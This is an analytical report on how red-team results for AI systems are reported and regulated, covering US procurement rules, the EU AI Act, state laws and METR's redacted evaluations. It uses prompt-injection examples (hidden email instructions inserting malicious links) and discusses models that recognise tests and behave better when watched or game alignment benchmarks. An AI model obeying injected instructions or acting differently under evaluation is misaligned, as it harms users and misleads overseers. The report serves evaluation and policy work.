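The NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz comes closest to filling the last column. Its templates have defined fields for describing datasets and models to the public, and organisations could publish the completed templates as data files. NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. But the templates describe only the model, not the filters around it, so they would not fit a red-team result for the meal-planning chatbot if one of its filters had blocked half the attacks.

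### Whether to standardise red teaming now

Amironesei and Dunietz left out whole systems because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature and found little research to build on. Critics could say that red teaming is also less mature and has little research behind it. Even for benchmarks, NIST says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". MLCommons had to withhold its jailbreak scores because the judge was unreliable.

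An early standard could make a weak method official. If a committee had standardised red teaming in 2022, it might well have chosen Ganguli and colleagues' method of letting crowdworkers rate their own attacks. Those ratings were unreliable, and the method would not have covered instructions hidden in an email. Companies might have kept using it because it was the recognised way to show they had tested a product.

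Waiting for a standard also has drawbacks, because developers will go on advertising products as red-teamed while buyers have no agreed basis for questioning that claim. Singapore's proposal describes current methods as fragmented and says that companies, including model developers, increasingly want a standard. Many organisations, especially in industry, have told NIST that standard documentation would take less time and expertise to write and to use.

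NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, because people use AI in so many different ways. A hospital could use it to plan a test that fits its own work, but the more closely the test fits that hospital, the less useful the result is to other hospitals.

The worry that standards will freeze an immature practice applies mainly to rules on how to attack a system. A required list of jailbreaks would soon be out of date. Rules on what to record should last longer, because readers will need the number of tries, the stopping rule and the judge's error rates no matter which attacks become popular.

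Terminology is also fairly safe to standardise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. The draft is meant to inform later standards, and its categories could help testers describe threat models consistently.

Reporting rules can still become outdated. A form designed for single prompts and answers would not suit an agent that does harm through a long series of actions. Amironesei and Dunietz allow for such changes with "profiles", which add fields and requirements to a basic template. Part 8 could take a similar approach. It could let testers choose the number of prompts but require them to report it, then add fields for agents once testers agree on what to record.

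## What government buyers and regulators ask for

ISO and IEC have not finished their specifications, so no recognised standard yet defines what a red-team report must contain. Governments have set their own requirements in the meantime. Government buyers can write them into contracts, which bind only the companies that want the sale, while regulators can bind every developer that a law covers, whether or not it sells to the government.

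### What US agencies must request from vendors

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and must not slant its answers towards an ideology. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into buying rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually cited as M-26-04, describes two tiers of information for agencies to request.

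The lower tier is compulsory. An agency that invites bids for a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

This tier covers benchmark scores only indirectly. According to the memo, the cards "often" include scores, along with a summary of the training and the risks the developer found. That wording doesn't make any of these mandatory, so a vendor whose card has no scores could still meet the minimum.

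The memo mentions red teaming only in the upper tier, which an agency may use if it needs more information for its planned use of the model. The agency can ask about the "use of red teaming" to protect against bias in the model's output, which the memo lists under training activities. A separate heading for evaluations covers the results and methods of bias tests, along with benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. An agency that requested everything in both tiers might therefore get a full table of benchmark scores and one sentence stating that the vendor red-teams each release for political bias.

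M-26-04 is in force until December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. It covers new purchases of language models, except for national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

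If an agency buys the email assistant that a scammer can hijack with a hidden instruction, the card it receives will probably describe the underlying model, tested without access to a mailbox. Vought recognises that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and that how much these vendors can disclose depends on the original developer's willingness to help. In the upper tier, the agency can ask such a vendor which filters, instructions and fine-tuning it has added. The answers would identify the target system more exactly, but the vendor is not required to have tested that system.

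The memo also tells agencies to limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. A hidden instruction that inserts a malicious link has little to do with ideology, so the agency would need another basis for requesting security results. A footnote allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the invitation to bid includes the relevant evaluation factors. The agency could announce that it will give credit for attack success rates on the complete assistant, reported with the number of tries and the judge's error rates. A vendor with only a model card could still bid but would score lower.

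M-26-04 adds to an earlier, more general memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), in which OMB told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memo and applies to invitations to bid issued after October 1, 2025. M-26-04 cites its advice that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product. That advice would apply if the vendor later let the email assistant send messages.

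### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can use, has gone further by proposing to write duties into the contract itself. It published a first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, and a revised draft followed on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

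Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers could use the clause from late September, and it took effect on October 19. It applies to purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that a contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors who develop, deploy or run the model for such a product. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

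**Documents.** GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to supply existing documents on request, including system cards, known limitations, performance figures and the methods used to test for breaches of the two principles. The government could not disclose confidential documents unless the law required it. The June revision added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), which collects reactions to the final text, contractors must still supply testing methods on request, although GSA cut the list of principles itself.

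A description of a testing method is of limited use without the results, but the clause does not separately require contractors to hand over red-team findings. A contractor could explain that it sends the model pairs of political questions and compares the answers, without revealing how often the answers differed.

**The government's own tests.** The government also has the more valuable right to run automated assessments of the system for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this right covers the system as deployed and configured for its users. A model card rarely gives buyers evidence so close to their own use. For example, a federal hospital could test its own questions about drug doses on the assistant its doctors use, with the same filters in place.

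The word "automated" suits benchmarks best. An agency could probably also use an automated attacker, because the purposes are broad, but the clause does not expressly give a team of people the right to spend two days attacking the system. The contractor's duty to help has also weakened. In March it had to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks, but now it only has to make its best efforts.

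GSA's draft also treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. A contractor that trained on an agency's private prompts would have breached its contract, though this would still have been hard to detect.

The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", which is hard to define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Two agencies that define it differently could get different failure rates from the same answers. Because the government may suspend use of a model at any time, a contractor could lose business over a score that nobody else could reproduce.

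A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the guardrails, increases bias or makes the system less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, so the notice comes after the change, as Zava notes.

Suppose an update to the email assistant raises the hidden instruction's success rate from 5% to 30%. A contractor that repeats its old attacks after every update will soon notice the increase and have to report it, but one that never repeats them may not identify the increase and so not have to report it. Even a proper notice might state only that internal tests found "reduced resistance to prompt injection", because the clause does not require figures from before and after the change.

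Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days if the change is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. During that time, an agency can run the same tests on both, which controls for the judge's standards and the difficulty of the prompts. The judge may still be less accurate on one model's answers, but testing both models this way is much better than comparing two developers' published scores.

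A contractor often does not control when a model is retired. If another company makes the model, the contractor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. An agency that used that version through an integrator could have had about 54 days left when the notice reached it. That is plenty of time to rerun an existing benchmark, but not much time to write a new one, hire red-teamers and fix what they find.

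**Records of an agent's actions.** For AI agents, the contractor must make available a summary of the intermediate steps the system records, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. If the email assistant produces a malicious link, the summary might show which message the instruction came from, which an engineer needs to know to reproduce the finding. The duty covers only what the system already records, so the buyer should look at a sample before relying on these summaries.

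### Testing before the purchase

Most of the GSA clause takes effect once an agency has a contract. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, proposed in 2024 that the US government require red teaming before it buys an AI system. Neither M-26-04 nor the GSA clause requires this.

The strongest reason to test before committing to a product is that the agency can still choose another. It can also have one team test every candidate. If the same testers spend two days on each of three assistants, with the same attack goals and rules for counting success, differences in tester skill affect the comparison much less than they would across reports from three vendors. The testers will learn as they go, so the agency should vary the order or give each product to a fresh team of similar skill.

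Cost is the main objection. If five testers spend two days on each of three products, testing takes 30 person-days, excluding the report, and a small agency may buy several such products a year. Testing only the final two or three candidates would reduce the cost. Agencies could also share results, but an assistant connected to one agency's case files is a different target system from the same product used in another agency's press office. The second agency would need to know how the first had configured the product before relying on its findings.

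A red-teaming requirement could also become a formality. If any red-teaming of the product satisfies it, the cheapest way to comply is a short exercise by a friendly team. An agency could avoid this by specifying the threat model and minimum effort itself.

In March 2025 the European Commission published updated model clauses that public bodies can choose to attach to their contracts for buying AI. The fuller version is for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. It requires the supplier to test the system before delivery and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's own environment. The supplier must also document the risks it identified, the measures it took and the tests it ran, and give the buyer that documentation by delivery.

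The American and European clauses complement each other. The GSA clause lets the buyer run its own tests, which is most useful to an agency with technical staff. The European clauses leave testing to the supplier and give the buyer a record of it, which a town council could use without employing a tester. But the supplier chooses many of the details, and the clauses have no standard fields for the number of tries or the attacker's effort. The council might therefore be unable to compare two products even if both suppliers met the contract's requirements.

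### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes testing duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the model's provider must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing.

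Providers of new models have had this duty since August 2, 2025, while those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty with fines. A provider must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act lists what the documentation should contain, including evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and a detailed description of the measures the provider put in place for adversarial testing.

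An industry code fills in much of the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Providers that do not sign must show this another way. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk and normally send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain:

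- a description of the model, its capabilities and how people are likely to use it
- the reasons why the provider considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the risk assessment and the model evaluations
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
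- the time, access and other resources that the evaluators had
- any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality

The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

None of the three 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues studied would have met the requirement to explain what would overturn the conclusion. A provider might now have to write, for example, that it considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable because jailbreaks take an expert several days, and that it would reconsider if anyone published a method that took an hour.

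The random examples are harder to use for red teaming than for benchmarks. In the invented exercise against the meal-planning chatbot, testers made 3,822 tries and the judge counted 31 successes. Five tries drawn at random would have only about a 4% chance of including a success. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need about 350 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly solves this by also requiring any exchange that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But the provider selects those exchanges, so a reader needs the random sample to check that the selection is fair.

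### Validity and reproducibility under the Code

Signatories must carry out their evaluations with high "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". Each guards against a different mistake.

Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself and isn't caused by a fault in the method. A test would lack it if its judge flagged 30% of harmless answers as harmful, or if the model had seen the questions in training. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If the testers were novices who gave up after an hour, a low attack success rate would be a poor guide to what a skilled criminal could do. Under the Code, testers should therefore work as hard at drawing out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.

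Reproducibility means that someone using the same inputs, code and conditions should get consistent results. This is fairly straightforward for a benchmark, but a second red team will take a different path from the first even with identical instructions. A reviewer can replay the first team's messages to check whether the findings are real, or give a new team the same goals and time to check whether the overall success rate is stable. The Code does not specify which kind of reproducibility a provider must achieve. A provider can make both checks possible by keeping full logs and recording the attack goals, budget and stopping rule.

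Signatories must also appoint qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Signatories that rely on either exception must justify doing so in the model report.

The AI Office therefore receives considerably more evidence than an ordinary buyer. The public gets at most a summary of the model report. Signatories must publish this summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Companies that build products on a model have a right to certain technical information, such as its architecture, input formats and training data, but the Act's list does not include evaluation results.

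The Code also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could meet every requirement without checking whether its model recommends satay to people with peanut allergies.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. By the time a covered developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report on its website. A model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The law's main testing duties apply only to covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

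The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of such risks from models they use internally.

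SB 53 does not require outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can say so and still comply. It also does not specify a test method, so the assessments might consist of benchmarks, red teaming or both. Because the law requires summaries, a developer could publish 40 pages of attack success rates or write that expert testing found no unacceptable risk.

The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may remove information from the published summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the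 published summary.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with wording close to that of California's law. The amended act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. It also requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

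The original New York text would have done more for reproducibility, because a summary rarely contains the prompts, settings and counting rules that a second tester needs. But developers can prepare one report for both states, and readers will not have to reconcile two sets of definitions.

### Federal orders of 2023 and 2026

The US federal government once required developers of the most powerful AI models to report red-team results to the Commerce Department and describe what they had done in response. The rule came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological data. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to include results from any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether the model made biological weapons easier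 to obtain or could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

The reports went to the government, not to the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect them every quarter, but it never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Under the interim rule, companies reported the results of tests they had conducted, so a company that tested less had less to report. A permanent rule would have needed to fix this weakness.

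A June 2026 executive order calls for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. Government testers can then set their own attack goals and would not have to rely on the developer's account. But 30 days is a short time to fully red-team a model, fix it, and retest it, and testers who examine an early version may miss problems that appear in the final product.

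The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. It cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June and OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

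Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the administration has refused to publish details of the framework, as The Information reported in early November 2026 in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep a list of working attacks secret, but much weaker ones to withhold the rules of the process, such as which models qualify, how long testers have and what happens when they find a problem. Without those rules, a buyer can't tell whether a model released after government access passed a demanding test, a brief one or none.

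### What readers can decide from the resulting reports

The rules put different evidence in front of different readers.

| Rule | Who receives the evidence | What it covers on red teaming | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Buying agency | Whether the vendor uses it against bias, if the agency asks | Yes |
| GSA clause | Buying agency | No separate duty to report findings | Yes, ahead of a formal rule |
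| EU AI Act | AI Office, on request | Documentation of adversarial testing | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with a possible public summary | Results, examples and outside reports | Yes, for signatories |
| SB 53 | Public | Summaries of risk assessments, by any method | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Public | Much the same as SB 53 | No, from January 2027 |
| 2023 order | Commerce Department | Results and the developer's response | No, revoked in 2025 |
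| June 2026 order | Federal government | Access to the model, with details unpublished | Yes, but voluntary |

The public can learn from a large developer's SB 53 report whether the developer assessed catastrophic risks, what it concluded and how far outsiders were involved. Readers can therefore notice if a developer tested alone, or if its conclusions changed between two models without explanation. The report usually lacks the detail needed to judge whether those conclusions were right. For example, "external experts found no reliable jailbreak" could describe six weeks of work by specialists or a single afternoon of testing.

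The AI Office is better placed to judge whether a provider's case is convincing, because it can look at examples, ask for more and question the provider's reasoning. Ranking two providers is harder, even for the AI Office, because each chooses its own attack goals, judges and number of tries.

Buyers ask the most specific questions but generally have the least suitable evidence for answering them. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two assistants that summarise patient records. The developers' public reports may help it rule out a company that discloses almost nothing, but they concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of these rules requires a developer to measure how often its model gets a dose wrong once connected to the hospital's records. A federal hospital that buys under the GSA clause can run that test itself, though perhaps only after signing. A private hospital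 would have to negotiate the same right, and should do so while both vendors are still competing for the contract.

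## Technical and institutional obstacles to a common reporting standard

Even if both vendors give the private hospital their red-team results in the same format, the hospital could still be misled. One vendor may have tested last year's version of its assistant, the other may have chosen a friendly red team, and the hospital would have nobody to ask which report deserves more trust. A shared format would solve some problems with red-team reporting, but others need law, money or better science.

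### Identifying the tested system

A model's name is the easiest part of a target system to record, but it doesn't identify the software that runs the model as an agent. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) describes research by the security company Lasso, which found that this software can influence red-teaming performance as much as the underlying model does. Reports should therefore identify the agent software used by both the target and the attacker, since automated attackers are often agents too.

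For the email assistant, an adequate identifier would record:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and the dates of the test |
| Access route | Which company's service ran the model, or what hardware |
| Instructions | The full text, or a code calculated from it |
| Filters | Each filter's version, and whether it was on |
| Agent software | Its name and version |
| Tools and data | Whether the assistant could read attachments, send messages or store memories |
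| Settings | Temperature, answer length and any limit on reasoning |

Vendors often want to keep their instructions secret. They can instead publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. The hospital can then compare the hash in the test report with the hash for the product on offer, but it has to trust the vendor to calculate both from the real instructions. A hash also can't show whether a change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake and deleting the rule against obeying instructions in emails both produce a new code.

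A vendor may not know about every change, because the company that runs the underlying model can update a filter on its own servers. Buyers can look for such changes by repeating an old attack, though this only checks for changes that affect that attack. Suppose the hidden instruction works on 5% of tries, and the buyer sends it 50 times a week and investigates after seven or more successes. If the tries are independent and nothing has changed, the buyer will get a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If an update has raised the rate to 30%, the check will miss the change in about one week in 400.

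Red-team results go out of date, even when a report identifies exactly what was tested. CSET describes them as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and says that tracking changes requires regular exercises. A report should therefore state when its results expire. If the model, its filters, its instructions or its tools change, the results should no longer count as valid for the new configuration until someone retests it.

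Results also need a time limit, because attackers learn new methods even when the system stays the same. The limit matters more when testers found no successful attack, since that result becomes weaker evidence as new attacks appear. A demonstrated attack remains valid evidence about the configuration tested. No research yet supports a specific limit. The six-monthly updates in the EU's Code of Practice are a reasonable default for the most capable models, but a newly published attack on the same model should trigger an immediate retest.

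### Findings that work only sometimes

The recipient of a finding has to know how many times to try it before concluding that it doesn't work. If the tries are independent, these are the numbers needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

| Success rate per try | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A reported rate is an estimate. If the researcher's message worked 30 times out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 22%, so the engineer should allow for 13 tries instead of nine. If the researcher reported a single success and stopped, the engineer would have very little idea how many tries to make.

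Testers can also overstate a success rate by reporting only their best attack. Suppose they write 100 prompts, each of which works 10% of the time, and try each one ten times. There is about a 72% chance that at least one prompt will succeed four or more times. If a prompt succeeds four times and testers report that it "works 40% of the time", they overstate its success rate by a factor of four. When a later test shows a lower rate, an engineer might credit a repair for a drop that was due to chance. To avoid this, testers should run the chosen prompt again, which takes little extra work, and report only the new tries.

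Sometimes the exact prompt stops working but a slightly different one succeeds. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI weakness with no known fix as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, much as software security separates types of weakness (CWE) from specific vulnerabilities (CVE). The email flaw would then have one entry for hidden instructions in messages and another for the researcher's particular wording, so an engineer could close the second while the first stayed open.

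CSET suggests measuring how much a repair has achieved by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another. Testers could compare the prompts that defeat the old and new versions of a model. If moving one comma makes the attack work again, the repair was probably superficial. Edit distance is only a rough guide to effort, because a program can add 500 random characters in an instant, while a person might need a week to think of one better word.

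Once a developer withdraws the version that the testers attacked, nobody outside the company can reproduce the finding, and the testers' logs are the only evidence left. A reporting standard can require testers to keep those logs, but continued access to an old version costs money and usually depends on the developer.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of ordinary tasks and in 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognised 90% of the tests, the measured rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, roughly a fifth of the rate in ordinary use. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

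Whether a model suspects a test matters less when testers are checking safeguards against misuse. A separate filter that blocks instructions for a chemical weapon can work the same way whether or not the model suspects a test, and a real criminal may pretend to be a tester. It matters more when testers want to know what an agent will do without an attacker. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

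Testers can report how often a model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, and give separate failure rates for runs with and without such a mention. A large difference between the rates would be a reason not to rely on the average. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the average is reliable, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Checking whether a model recognised a test requires access to its written reasoning, which developers can withhold. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for its evaluation. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with what the developer sees after release. A reporting format can include this information, but making tests that a model can't recognise is still a research problem.

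### Secrecy and METR's redacted evidence

*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) describes a dilemma about disclosure. Publishing red-team results holds developers to account, but a detailed description of a jailbreak may help the next attacker. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for sharing some safety evidence with outside evaluators but not with the public.

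Conclusions that rest on secret evidence can be hard to check. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Red-team reports can also involve an outsider who sees confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion, though this assessment was not a red-team exercise because nobody was trying to make a model fail.

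METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

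Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If an evaluator reports that an attack worked 30 times out of 100, readers mainly have to trust its honesty. When the evidence is ambiguous, they also have to trust its judgement, because another expert might have interpreted the same material differently.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

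Summaries can also leave out uncertainty. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators.

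In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was equally consistent with an estimate of 1.97 and one of 1.2. Readers would have learned much more from a field for the estimate and its margin of error, if Anthropic had been willing to fill it in.

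### Tiered disclosure and outside attestation

Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. For red-team results, it might work like this:

| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Target system, threat model, numbers of goals and tries, judge's error rates, results, list of omissions | Whether the test was relevant and thorough |
| Buyer, under a confidentiality agreement | Results for each goal, open findings, progress on repairs | Whether the weaknesses matter for its own use |
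| Government body or independent evaluator | Prompts, full transcripts, details of safeguards | Whether the attacks work and the judge was right |

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

The public tier needs to include very few secrets. A developer can state that testers reached 4 of 100 chemical-weapon goals, with up to 50 tries per goal, without printing any prompts. But whoever assigns information to the tiers can hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Developers should therefore list each omission with the reason for it, and publish a hash of the complete file on the day the public report appears. An official who reads the file later can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it since,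 but not that it was complete when the hash was published.

Sharing secret information with more organizations also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR (2026) reports that it had two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it has since spent more on security. A small evaluator that holds working jailbreaks for several companies' models would need similar protection and the funding for it.

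Readers who can't see the evidence may have to rely on a statement from someone who has. STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, allows this, but such statements vary in value. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would miss. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report. However, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A report can therefore have no redactions because the company never included the sensitive material.

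Outside reviewers can still be useful critics. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was an internal survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. Someone who read only the summary could not have judged that. A bare statement that an independent party has reviewed the results is of little use, so an attestation should state what the reviewer read, what it tested itself, what it asked for and did not receive, and whether the missing material could change its conclusion.

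### Legal risk and access for outside testers

Attestation depends on evaluators invited by the developer. Other researchers may find flaws that neither the developer nor those evaluators looked for, but they take a legal risk in doing so. Longpre and Appel point out that a developer's terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research. They say many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected companies.

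The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its published testing rules. A researcher attacking an email assistant, for example, would know beforehand that the rules allow using a test account but not reading a stranger's mail.

A developer that promises not to act against researchers who follow its rules can still act against criminals who claim to be researchers, such as those who steal data or sell an attack. The risk to an honest developer therefore seems small compared with the value of the reports. A more serious weakness is that the promise binds only the developer that makes it, so a prosecutor, or another company whose data the researcher reached by accident, can still take action. A reporting format can't give researchers any legal protection, though a law could protect them more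 widely than a developer's promise does.

Sinha and colleagues set out duties for the host organisation and the testers. The host defines the scope and the threats of interest, protects testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. Testers stay within the agreed limits and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. The two sides also agree who will warn other affected companies. Security testers normally settle such matters in written rules of engagement before they begin. In AI, Sinha and colleagues find that leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research, and that researchers often skip responsible disclosure.

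In one example of poor coordination, researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. A common report format would have made the warning easier to pass on, but someone would still have had to send it, and Google would have had to act on it.

Public red-teaming events offer another, limited form of access. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that these events let the public evaluate systems companies have already built, but not shape systems still in development. For example, a nurse could show that an assistant gets doses wrong, but would have had no say in whether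 it should advise on doses at all.

Singh and colleagues also note that red teaming in other fields often exposes organisational gaps that can lead to failures. A form with fields only for prompts and answers has nowhere to record such a gap. If the email assistant's red team discovered that nobody at the company had the authority to delay a release, that might be its most important finding.

### Incentives and independence

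A developer usually knows more about its system than anyone else, so it has good reason to help plan the tests, but it also has a commercial interest in the results. Developers often choose the testers, decide what they may attack and influence the published wording. The terms of three METR engagements show how much such arrangements can vary, even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes one of these engagements.

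| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Information from Anthropic, with a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final version |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
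| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

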